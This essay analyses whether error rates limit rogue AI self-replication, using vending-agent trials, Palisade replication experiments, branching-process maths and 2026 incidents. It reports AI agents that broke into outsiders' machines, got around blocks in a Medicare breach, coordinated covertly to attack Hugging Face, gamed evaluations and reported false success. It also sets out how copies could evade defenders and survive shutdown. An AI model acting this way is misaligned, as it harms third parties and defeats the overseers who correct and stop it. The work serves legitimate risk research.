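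Its operators responded by adding a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive and agree prices with Claudius. People made this repair to the harness, so it is little evidence of whether Claudius could have corrected itself. A second agent is not a reliable remedy either, because a supervisor has no reason to object if it accepts the same false premise as the agent it supervises. Futurism describes a trial in a newspaper's office where one agent ran a vending kiosk and another acted as chief executive. They started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business financially.

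Claudius also had more help than an unsupervised agent would. People reviewed its purchase requests, stepped in when it got stuck and did all the physical work. Without them, some of its mistakes would presumably have cost more. But it also faced staff who enjoyed tricking it, and an agent renting servers from an automated website would face less trickery.

Newer models do better in simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor to the original test. An agent must run the business for a simulated year, over many millions of tokens, while coping with disruptions and with suppliers who act against its interests. The score is the average of five runs, which reduces the effect of a single lucky year. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on this test, and calls this result a major improvement on the failed office trial.

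The most recent results come from a competitive version in August 2026. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines on a busy San Francisco street for a simulated year and could email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The models discussed setting prices together, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon undercut it.

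A year of profitable trading, in contrast to a breakdown over a $2 fee, suggests that the best models can now keep a simulated business going through ordinary setbacks, which is much of what persistence requires. But an agent can stay solvent while making many poor decisions that it never corrects, and these agents were still far from getting everything right. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy in Vending-Bench 2 would earn about $63,000 in a year, though that figure is not directly comparable with the agents' results in the competitive version, where rivalry lowers profits.

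This weakens the analogy between running a business and completing a chain of steps. One unrepaired error can ruin the whole chain, but a business can survive hundreds of them as long as its income covers its costs. An agent that had to pay for its own servers would usually be in the same position as the business. It would need to avoid only the errors that empty its account or make it stop working.

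### Mistakes that produce no warning

An agent can keep a false belief about its situation through a long series of successful actions, because each command works as expected. This happened in several incidents during Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, in which models attacked fictional targets but could reach the real internet because of a configuration error.

In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that was already in use. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model tried to leave the exercise eight times but had no way to. It then looked for other ways to finish the task, found a machine that belonged to an outside organisation, and broke into it. Only 1% of the passages in its written reasoning mentioned that the machine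 might have nothing to do with the exercise.

The model did not correct its mistake when Anthropic later asked it about the machine. In 79% of its answers, it described the machine as a target that someone had built for the exercise. In the other 21%, it accepted that the machine was real but still treated it as a legitimate target. It never suggested that the machine probably belonged to an outsider. Huang and colleagues had likewise found that models did not reliably correct themselves when asked to look again without new evidence.

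Accurate evidence can also mislead an agent. Virtualization Review (2026) reports another of these incidents, in which a model concluded that its surroundings were simulated partly because the computer's clock gave the year as 2026. The year was correct, but the model had presumably learned from text written before then, so the date looked fake to it. An agent with outdated knowledge may make this kind of mistake repeatedly, and retrying with the same model would not help.

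A third model did correct itself, but only after causing harm. When it failed to reach the fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an application that belonged to somebody else. It then recognised that the machine had no connection to the exercise and stopped without being told to. This shows that agents can revise a false belief about their situation during a run. Virtualization Review adds that none of the models in these incidents tried to copy itself.

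Such mistakes would not necessarily stop an agent from replicating. An agent that is wrong about who owns a machine can still put a working copy of itself there. But the error may lead it to act conspicuously, or to attack a target that a better-informed agent would have left alone.

### False reports of success

An agent that mistakes a failure for a success will not try to correct it. Luo and colleagues and *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* both found that agents often report success when they have failed. In ordinary work, a user can check the result and complain, but an unsupervised agent has no user, so a false report can remain in its notes and its copies' notes.

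The effect grows with the length of the chain. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong and repairs 90% of those errors, but never notices the rest. It will always report success, but about 10% of its reports will be false after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. An agent that noticed the remaining errors but could not repair them would fail just as often, though it would detect that it had to try again.

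Some false reports are honest mistakes, and in others the agent has satisfied a test's literal requirements but not its purpose. Anthropic saw the second problem when it let nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6 research, without human direction, how well a weak AI model can teach a stronger one. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the agents recovered 97% of the performance gap between the two models, compared with 23% for two human researchers. The agents could measure their progress on an evaluation server, which let them discard ideas that did not work. But they also repeatedly tried to game the evaluation, and their best method brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic applied it to one of its production models.

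A replicating agent could make the same mistake if it judged its copies only by whether they answer a message. It might get good at producing copies that respond but cannot replicate, and it would discover the fault only if it waited to see whether they made copies of their own.

Guan and colleagues had separate programs inspect each machine for a running copy, and counted a success only when the inspection agreed with the worm's logs. The logs alone were not proof, because the worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failure. An agent can likewise have ordinary software test a copy instead of asking a model whether it looks finished. The phase checks in the researchers' harness worked this way, and are probably a large part of why a fairly weak model could sustain five generations of copies.

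### Which errors agents now repair

Agents now repair many errors that quickly produce a clear message, such as a missing program, a denied permission or a model that will not start. They can also abandon a plan that is not working, at least when the harness records failures and forces a change. Such problems are common in the middle of the replication chain, where the agent copies files and starts software. The fourth premise is therefore false as a general claim.

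Agents are less reliable when they know what to do but lack the skill to do it exactly. The computer reports these errors too, but the agent may try several corrections without finding one that works. Most failed takeovers in Guan and colleagues' experiment were of this type. The researchers expect the problem to shrink as models get better at writing code, and tools or inherited notes can reduce it without changing the model.

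Agents are least likely to repair errors that produce no error message. These include a false belief about the situation, a poor business decision whose cost appears weeks later, and a copy of the agent that runs but cannot copy itself. Judging by the vending simulations, newer models seem to make fewer disastrous mistakes of this kind over long runs, but there is little evidence that they catch the ones they make.

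As agents get better at fixing visible errors, hidden errors cause a larger share of the remaining failures. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of steps. Four-fifths of these errors produce a message, and the agent repairs 95% of them. The rest are hidden, and it repairs only 20% of those. It would then finish a 100-step chain 82% of the time. Repairing every visible error would raise this only to 85%, while repairing 60% of the hidden ones would raise it to 89%. An agent could get most of that improvement by testing its own work better, using the kinds of tests people already write for ordinary software.

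## Failures that end the attempt

A failure is terminal if the agent loses something it needs to try again and can't replace. Other failures are recoverable, meaning the agent loses time or money but can still retry. The retry formula treats every failure as recoverable, while the fifth premise of the argument from compounding errors treats every failure as terminal. In practice, some failures are terminal and others are recoverable, so the agent's chances of success depend on the proportion of each.

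### Which failures are terminal

Few failures end the attempt in every case. Most end it only if the agent has no spare machine or savings, and otherwise just delay it.

| Failure | Recoverable if | Terminal if |
|---|---|---|
| A mistyped command | It only produces an error message | It stops the agent's own process and nothing restarts it |
| A frozen payment account | The agent has another way to pay | The account paid for its only server |
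| Spent funds | Income arrives before the next bill | The provider switches the server off first |
| A deleted only copy of the weights | The agent is still running and can download them again | The weights are private, or nothing is left running to fetch them |
| Discovery by defenders | They clean one machine and miss another | They remove every copy and close every account |

An agent is most fragile at the start, when it may have one machine and one source of money. The first copy it gets working on another machine is also its first backup. A person who launched the agent on several machines at once would let it skip this phase.

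An agent that rents its model has no large file to lose, but if all its copies pay through one account, the provider can stop them all at once.

### The chance of succeeding first

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, fails terminally with probability d, and otherwise fails in a way that lets the agent try again. The agent succeeds on its first attempt with probability s. It gets a second attempt with probability 1 − s − d and again succeeds with probability s, and so on. If nothing else limits the number of attempts, its total chance of success is

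s + (1 − s − d)s + (1 − s − d)²s + … = s/(s + d).

The rate of recoverable failures affects how long the agent takes, which is 1/(s + d) attempts on average, but not the result.

| Success per attempt (s) | Terminal failure per attempt (d) | Chance of eventual success | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 83% | 17 |
| 5% | 20% | 20% | 4 |
| 50% | 10% | 83% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 20% | 71% | 1.4 |

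Protection depends on how often failures are terminal rather than on how often agents fail. The agents in the first two rows both fail 95% of the time, but one will probably replicate and the other probably won't. The agent in the third row is ten times as likely as the one in the first row to succeed on each attempt, but also ten times as likely to fail terminally, so the two are equally likely to succeed eventually.

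If the agent runs out of time or money first, its chance is lower. With s = 5% and d = 1%, it has a 38% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and an 80% chance within fifty. The formula also assumes that s stays the same, and an agent that lacks a necessary skill still has no chance.

Terminal failures still compound over a chain of stages. Suppose an agent must complete four stages, has a 30% chance of success on each attempt at a stage, and keeps its progress after a recoverable failure. If 1% of attempts fail terminally, it has an 88% chance of finishing the chain. If 10% do, its chance falls to 32%. The original argument is right about terminal failures but wrongly treats recoverable failures the same way.

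Some terminal risks grow with time instead of with the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt takes an hour and succeeds 5% of the time unless defenders interrupt it, and that defenders have the same chance of finding and removing the agent each hour. If they take a median of ten days, the figure Air and colleagues cite for detecting an intrusion, the agent succeeds before being removed 95% of the time. With a median of one day, its chance is 63%, and with a median of one hour it is 5%. Faster detection can therefore protect against an agent whose reliability has not changed.

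### From a failure to a shutdown

Someone who accepts this arithmetic could still argue that errors protect against replication, because a clumsy agent leaves so many traces that failures it could otherwise recover from soon expose it and end the attempt.

A failure stops an agent for good only if it produces a sign, somebody investigates, and the response removes the agent completely. Suppose an agent fails in 95% of attempts and one failure in five triggers an alert. If defenders investigate half of the alerts and half of those investigations lead to complete removal, the chance that a given attempt ends in removal, d, is about 4.75%. An agent that succeeds in 5% of attempts and keeps trying would then have a 51% chance of succeeding before it is removed. If every alert led to complete removal, d would be 19% and the agent's chance would fall to 21%. The protection comes mostly from the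 defenders, and the same errors protect much less when defenders respond slowly or only in part.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched the agents, and they were trying to pass a test rather than copy themselves, so this was not self-replication. But the incident is unusually good evidence about failure and discovery, because the agents failed constantly and two companies had the chance to notice.

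*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days that two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent at OpenAI studying the agents' records. The test asked each agent to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other but found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

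Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions in the attack. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them failed, but that together they gradually opened a path. OpenAI found that the agents went from running commands on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator access to several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face attributed this partly to how quickly agents can try another path when one fails.

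The agents also avoided some irreversible mistakes. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Forlini that whenever an agent issued a destructive command to the cloud service, the agent used a setting that simulates the command instead of running it. An agent that simulates its riskiest actions first lowers d, even if it makes as many errors as before.

Some agents suffered terminal failures, but the group benefited from them. Wijk and colleagues describe experiments in which an agent risked failing its own task to get information for the others. For example, agents volunteered to disable their own target software to see what would happen, although they could not restore it if the experiment failed. Other agents recruited those with little budget left to take such risks. Several agents crashed or ended their own runs this way, and the rest continued, using the results.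 A rate of terminal failure measured on single agents would therefore overstate the risk to a group that shares its findings.

A single cause could still stop many of the agents at once. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack that the investigators had identified. Wijk and colleagues do not know why. The attack then lost momentum, partly because it had produced nothing useful about the scorer. In the period examined, the agents' persistence did not produce a general way to cheat the test, which may have been impossible.

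### How the two companies noticed

OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several signs that staff saw before they understood what was happening. An internal team observed agents using messages and reaching the internet without permission as early as May, before the main alerts.

| Date | Sign | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity | Staff traced it to the test and advised that the run could continue |
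| 4–5 July | Heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the package store, and an alert followed | Staff took the store offline, cancelled the agents' login details and blocked known weaknesses |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff began stopping the tests and linked them to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

The outage on 4 July is the best support in this case for the claim that clumsiness leads to discovery. The agents overloaded a service they depended on, and the investigation that followed ended their access. But OpenAI's leaders did not grasp the importance of the messages between agents, and testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, new agents had found another way to leave each other messages.

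OpenAI's staff started the new runs, so the agents did not recover from that setback on their own. An unsupervised agent would have needed a surviving copy or some other means of restarting. The episode does show that investigators can discover only part of what agents are doing. They found the break-in and repaired the weaknesses they knew of without learning how far the agents were cooperating.

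Hugging Face noticed the attack independently. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a combination of security signals, which language models help the company sort, exposed the intrusion. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, two days after they first ran commands on its machines. That is much faster than the ten-day median, but the agents needed less than a day to gain extensive access. Agents that try thousands of things leave a great deal of evidence, which defenders can now analyze with AI. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, while such work usually takes days.

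Even so, Hugging Face did not know whose model was involved when it published its account on 16 July. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI took until 23 July to report that it had shut down all work involving that family of internal models, and it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. OpenAI owned the models and the computers they ran on, advantages that defenders chasing copies across other people's machines would not have.

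### Incidents that went unnoticed for months

Two other incidents in 2026 took far longer to come to light. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a different government agency, then succeeded at the Medicare portal.

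The failure at the first agency did not protect the second. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had found a way around blocks that had been telling it "no", as Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*. Government systems did not detect the breach. OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs, and emailed the Australian authorities on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to a public tip inbox, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours, Information Age reports.

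In the other incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026), Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police said the delay in detecting and reporting it was unacceptable.

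In the case described in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026), a filter marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators, and the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic contacted them. The agent's action failed, but nobody learned from the failure that an AI agent was responsible. Automatic defences stop huge numbers of unwanted messages and login attempts every day, and an agent's failures can go unnoticed among them.

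Neither agent was trying to replicate. A copy that runs on GPUs for weeks leaves more traces than a single visit to a website, so a replicating agent should be easier to find. But these are only the incidents that somebody eventually found, and in both cases the agent's developer found them by checking its own records. An agent running on stolen weights would have no developer with records to check.

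METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), as summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), found that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised deployment but could not hide a sizeable one from an active investigation or keep it running against a determined shutdown. In the formula's terms, d was high once an investigation had begun, but the summer's incidents suggest that it can be low until then.

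### Whether sellers of computing power could shut agents out

Discovery is terminal only if the agent cannot get another machine. Suppose defenders find an agent in 20% of its attempts, but it secures a replacement three times out of four. Its rate of terminal failure is then 5%. If it also succeeds in 5% of attempts, its chance of replicating before a terminal failure is 50%, compared with 20% if every discovery were terminal. Researchers disagree about how easily an agent could find a replacement, particularly about whether the companies that sell and rent GPUs could refuse to supply one.

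Those who think sellers of computing power could end an attempt often concede that an agent might make money through online crime, which is hard to stop, but they expect it to get caught when it spends the money. The GPUs that run the best models are expensive, and a fairly small number of companies control most of them and can check who their customers are. If the agent steals computing power instead, the owner could be renting out those machines, so they have a strong reason to notice the theft, and they can wipe the machines. More copies of the agent also leave more payments and network traffic to trace. Defenders would also have many more copies of equally good or better models working for them.

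Others doubt that refusal by some sellers would be enough. GPUs are spread around the world, many of them in gaming computers that nobody tracks, and some sellers ask few questions. An agent could also pay people to buy or rent GPUs on its behalf. If one country imposed strict checks, another might not, and an agent needs only one willing seller. If its copies split into groups that shared no accounts or machines, investigators would have to find each group separately. An agent could also avoid sellers' checks by stealing computing power, and many owners of ordinary computers neglect their security.

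According to Longterm Wiki's summary, METR concluded in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* that authorities would probably find it impractical to locate and shut down hidden groups of machines run by agents with expert cybersecurity skills. Its researchers disagreed about whether minimally capable agents were likely to reach a dangerous scale, which they put at more than the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs.

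Scale explains much of the disagreement. At $2 per GPU per hour, 10,000 GPUs cost about $175 million a year, which would be hard to earn and spend without attracting attention. Two GPUs, enough to run Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, cost about $35,000 a year. Sellers could plausibly prevent the larger purchase but would struggle to prevent every smaller one. Both sides can therefore be right if checks on customers limit the number of agents without eliminating them.

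The size of the model also matters. GLM-5.2 needs at least two servers with eight H100s each, and the few sellers that offer such machines can watch their customers closely. Sellers can't control a model that fits on a gaming computer, but Anthropic's October experiment suggests that an agent that small may be too weak to replicate. However, Guan and colleagues' worm used a fairly small model, and its harness made up for many of the model's weaknesses. Each improvement in small models or their harnesses would reduce the number of agents that sellers could stop.

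## When copies multiply despite failures

When an agent has no copies, a terminal failure ends its attempt to replicate, but in a population it removes only one copy. The sixth premise of the argument from compounding errors is that a low success rate cannot sustain a growing population. Whether that is true therefore depends on how many successors a copy must leave before it stops working.

Mathematicians use a branching process to model whether a population grows or dies out. In this model, each individual leaves a random number of successors, independently of the others. Francis Galton and Henry Watson developed it in the 1870s to work out how often family names die out. For agents, the key quantity is the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of working copies that one copy makes before it breaks down or someone removes it. Epidemiologists use the same measure for how many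 people one infected person infects.

### The threshold at one

If R is below one, each generation is smaller on average than the one before, and the population is certain to die out. If R is exactly one, random variation still makes it die out eventually. If R is above one, the population can die out by chance while it is small, but otherwise it grows exponentially until conditions change.

Suppose each copy makes five attempts to replicate before defenders remove it, and 33% of attempts succeed. R is then 5 × 0.33, or 1.65. The first copy fails all five times with probability 0.67^5, or 13.5%, which ends the line immediately. The line can also end later, if the first copy's successors all fail. Let q be the chance that a line started by one copy dies out for any of these reasons. An attempt leaves no lasting descendants if it fails, or if it succeeds and the new copy's line dies out. This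 has to happen in all five attempts, so

q = (0.67 + 0.33q)^5.

The smallest solution, about 0.23, is the probability that the line dies out. If only 15% of attempts succeed, R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, is 0.75. Every line then dies out, after an average of four copies including the first.

| Success per attempt | Reproduction number with five attempts | Chance of dying out from one copy | Chance of dying out from three copies |
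|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.75 | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 1.25 | 55% | 17% |
| 33% | 1.65 | 23% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2.50 | 4% | 0.005% |

With five attempts per copy, the population can grow once the success rate passes 20%. With twenty attempts, the threshold is 5%. On a 100-step chain, an agent passes the first threshold if it completes each step slightly more than 98.4% of the time, and the second at just over 97%. The sixth premise therefore holds only when the success rate multiplied by the number of attempts is no more than one.

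Starting with several copies protects a population against early bad luck. If each copy's line dies out with probability q, independently of the others, then all the lines die out with probability q^m, where m is the number of starting copies. At 33% success, a population that has reached ten copies has about one chance in two million of dying out by luck alone. A population whose R is below one will still die out however many copies it starts with, but extra copies make it larger and longer-lived. With an R of 0.75, a hundred starting copies would lead to about 400 copies in all, and the average number alive would fall below one after 17 generations.

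Copies of the same agent do not fail independently, because they share weaknesses. If there is a 20% chance that no machine within reach can run the model, there is at least a 20% chance that all lines of copies will fail, however many copies there are at the start. A software update could also stop many copies at once.

The number of attempts will also vary from copy to copy. If every attempt carries the same risk of ending the copy, some copies disappear at once and others make dozens of successors. The chance that a line dies out is then 1/R, which is 61% for an R of 1.65, compared with 23% if every copy makes exactly five attempts. A line still needs an R above one to have any chance of lasting indefinitely. Here R equals s/d, where s is the chance that an attempt produces a copy and d is the chance that it ends in a terminal failure. An agent that succeeds in 5% of attempts and fails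 terminally in 1% has an R of 5. If 20% of its attempts fail terminally, R is 0.25.

Defenders can stop the growth without blocking every copy. If R is 1.65, they need to prevent only about two in five of the replications that would otherwise succeed. An agent's errors make this easier by lowering R before defenders do anything.

### Palisade's replication experiments

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research measured how often replication attempts succeed under easy conditions. In a typical run, the agent was in one isolated container and a web application with a single planted weakness was in another. They told the agent to break into the application's machine and set up a working copy there, giving it the target's address but not naming the weakness. A run counted as a success if the copied model answered requests.

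The agents based on Qwen models copied their own weights and harness. The agents based on Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, so they did not replicate in the strict sense. These are the results on the same first target, leaving out refusals:

| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 6% |
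| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 31 | 13% |
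| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 33% |

The rise from 6% to 81% within the Claude family took nine months and came mostly from getting better at moving large files and setting up software, not from better hacking. An agent can make many small errors in these tasks. Opus 4 took control of the target in all 36 runs but transferred the weights in only 8. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 runs and transferred the weights in all 35.

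With five attempts per copy, these success rates would give an R of 1.65 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.95 for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, but the samples are too small for precise estimates. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, so its true success rate could plausibly be from 22% to 47%, giving an R between 1.1 and 2.4. The range for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B is 0.5 to 1.6, which includes both certain extinction and rapid growth. Nobody has measured how many attempts a copy would get outside a laboratory, so R is even less certain there.

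After the first generation, R depends on the installed model rather than the original agent. Opus 4.6 would make about four copies in five attempts, but all of them would run on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. If each of those copies made 0.95 copies on average, the population would slowly shrink and die out.

Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. They rented four virtual machines from cloud providers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian one with a single prompt. The agent broke into the American machine, copied its own weights, harness and instructions there, and started the copy. That copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the copy there did the same to the Indian one. Each target had a different type of weakness. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy, and the researchers ended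 it while the last copy was still working.

At 33% per machine, three successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time, so the sequence shows that replication can continue but not that it usually would. It also never branched, since each copy had one target. In a separate variant run on containers, the agent setting up the copy also had to launch it against the next target. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 2 of 32 runs and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in 1 of 16. These rates of about 6% are closer to the rate a branching model should use, because a copy that answers questions but never starts work makes no further copies.

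### How much the easy targets matter

Security experts objected mainly that the targets were too easy to attack. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly compares the test environments to soft jelly. An expert in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considers the system a worm, a decades-old type of malware, with a planner attached. The experts who spoke to Live Science worried more about criminals automating known methods than about AI models getting out of control.

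Air and colleagues concede much of this. Their targets had no firewalls, limits on repeated requests or intrusion-detection software, and the applications contained login details for the underlying machine, which real applications rarely do. They reply that AI models are getting better at breaking in, and that their main contribution is showing what happens after a break-in. They also told Live Science that the trajectory matters more than the present level. R would be the same whether criminals launched the agent, as in the experts' scenario, or it started on its own, though criminals might start with more copies.

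The objection lowers the estimate of R. If real machines were ten times as hard to take over, Qwen3.6-27B's success rate would fall from 33% to 3.3%, and each copy would need more than 30 attempts to keep the population growing. At an hour per attempt, that is less than a day and a half. A copy that survived for ten days could make 240 attempts and leave eight successors on average. This calculation assumes that suitable targets are available and that the extra attempts do not get the copy caught sooner. It also fails if most real machines are impossible for the model to take over, not just harder.

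### The supply of targets

Palisade also published a simulator that extrapolates from the experiments to the spread of agents on the real internet. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets and projects about 13,000 copies after twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. That is one doubling every 53 minutes, almost exactly the time per copy in the four-country experiment. At the same pace there would be about 170 million copies after a day, each on its own GPU server. There are far fewer exposed, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs, so growth would slow long before then.

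A limited supply of suitable machines lowers R as the population grows. If copies choose targets at random and half of them already run a copy, the copies waste half of their attempts. A population that begins with an R of 1.65 would stop growing once copies occupied about 39% of the machines. Copies that kept a shared list of occupied machines would waste fewer attempts but would still run out of targets eventually.

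*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines past worms and identifies the main bottleneck as instead developing what it calls elite exploits. These are methods of breaking in that work on widely used software, give the attacker extensive control, and do not require a user to click on anything. A conventional worm depends on such a method because it repeats the same attack everywhere, whereas an AI agent depends on it less because it can look for a different weakness on each machine, as the agents did in Palisade's experiment. But this search takes time on every target, so the agent spreads much more slowly than a conventional worm.

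### Slow copies on cheap devices

Agents could target far more cheap household devices than GPU servers. Anthropic's October 2026 study estimated how fast agents could spread across these devices. Its researchers split Gemma4-26B-A4B among 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that each box held two of the model's layers and that the group produced 0.39 tokens per second. At that speed, writing 1,000 tokens takes 43 minutes.

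Anthropic used such measurements, along with the number of tokens needed to set up a model, to estimate how long an agent on these boxes would take to get a model running on a new host. Tom's Hardware reports the estimates as 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma4-26B-A4B. A conventional worm can start working on a new machine within seconds if the machine is the expected kind.

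A slow copy makes fewer attempts to replicate before somebody removes it, which lowers R even if its success rate stays the same. La Nouvelle Tribune cites removal figures for Mirai, a network of hijacked devices that appeared in 2016. When internet providers quarantined infected customers, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers. If the removal rate was constant, an infection lasted 5.5 days on average with quarantine and 10.4 days without it.

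The table applies those removal rates to an agent that works on one new copy at a time. It shows the success rate per attempt at which R reaches one, counting only attempts that finish before the agent is removed.

| Time per attempt | Success rate needed without notification | Success rate needed with quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 28 hours | 12% | 23% |
| 51 hours | 23% | 47% |
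| 71 hours | 33% | 71% |
| 150 hours | 82% | Impossible |

The agent can fail more than 99% of the time and still spread if it makes one attempt per hour, but if each attempt takes 150 hours, it would die out under quarantine even if it never failed. Slowness and errors reinforce each other because a slow agent has few attempts to make up for its failures.

The rows for 71 and 150 hours are too favourable to the agent, because Gemma4-26B-A4B needs 15 boxes. If each box lasts 10.4 days on average without notification, the first of the 15 disappears after about 17 hours on average. The agent would have to keep spare boxes and move parts of the model onto them, or it would stop long before it finished a copy. However, the Mirai figures may be too unfavourable to the agent, because Mirai ran only in a device's memory, so a restart removed it, while an agent could store its files permanently.

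The agent could also save time by turning what it learns into ordinary programs. Once it had worked out how to set up one type of television box, a program could repeat the procedure on identical boxes in much less time. Tom's Hardware suggests a similar hybrid, with conventional code handling routine work and the model dealing with the unexpected. The estimates of 28 to 150 hours would then apply mainly to the first device of each type, and R would be much higher on a network with many identical devices.

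As an example of population size, Anthropic used Kimwolf, a network that had hijacked more than two million devices. A fleet that large could run about 133,000 instances of Gemma4-26B-A4B, using 15 devices each. Together they would have only about as much computing capacity as 40 H100 GPUs, which would cost about $700,000 a year to rent at $2 per GPU per hour. A population can therefore be very large and hard to remove while having little computing power for anything else.

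Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 years of agents' working time, even at 28 hours per device. That figure adds up the time of all copies, which work in parallel. Growing from one instance of Gemma4-26B-A4B to 133,000 takes 17 doublings. At 71 to 150 hours each, that is 50 to 106 days if no attempt fails and nobody removes any copies. With realistic failures and removals, it would take longer or never happen. The process would also generate heavy network traffic, because agents would send files of several gigabytes and the parts of each divided model would communicate constantly.

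In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls the study an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thinks the scenario is worth considering but does not treat it as a prediction. The study supports this caution, since GLM-5.2, which spread across all eight machines in most of Anthropic's trials, is far too large for the devices in that scenario.

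Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Zhou and Freeman expect the population of copies to double in a matter of days, and point out that it would have no central point that anyone could shut off. Their projection rests on a general index of AI capability, so it does not directly predict how reliably a small model would complete this particular chain. Better models would also not make the devices any faster.

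### Whether defects accumulate over generations

R could also fall because copies get worse. If each copy inherits its parent's faults and adds a few of its own, errors will compound across generations as well as within a single attempt. Whether this happens depends on what the agent copies.

Weights are a file, and computers can copy files exactly. A program can check a copy by comparing its checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, with the original's. If the two differ, the file has changed and the agent can send it again. A hundredth-generation copy of the weights can therefore be identical to the first. If the model is open, any copy of the agent can also replace damaged weights by downloading them again.

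The software setup around the weights varies more between copies than the weights do, because each agent has to adapt it to a new machine. Air and colleagues found that copies differed in their folder locations, startup scripts and configuration formats. Any of these differences can introduce a fault that does no harm until the copy tries to replicate.

Success rates fell over the generations in the container experiments. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first target. Copies from successful runs succeeded in 9% of runs against a second target, and copies from the next generation succeeded in 6% against a third group of targets. The decline could reflect accumulating defects or the change in targets. However, the later copies took control of their targets more often, in 94% and 96% of runs, compared with 64% for the original.

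The decline came in the steps after the weights were transferred. All 9 of the original agent's runs that got that far produced a working copy, compared with 10 of 22 in the next generation and 6 of 16 in the one after. Inherited faults in the setup might be responsible, but the test was also stricter in the later generations, where success also required launching the agent for the next target. Separating these causes would require giving an original agent and its distant descendants the same target under the same rules.

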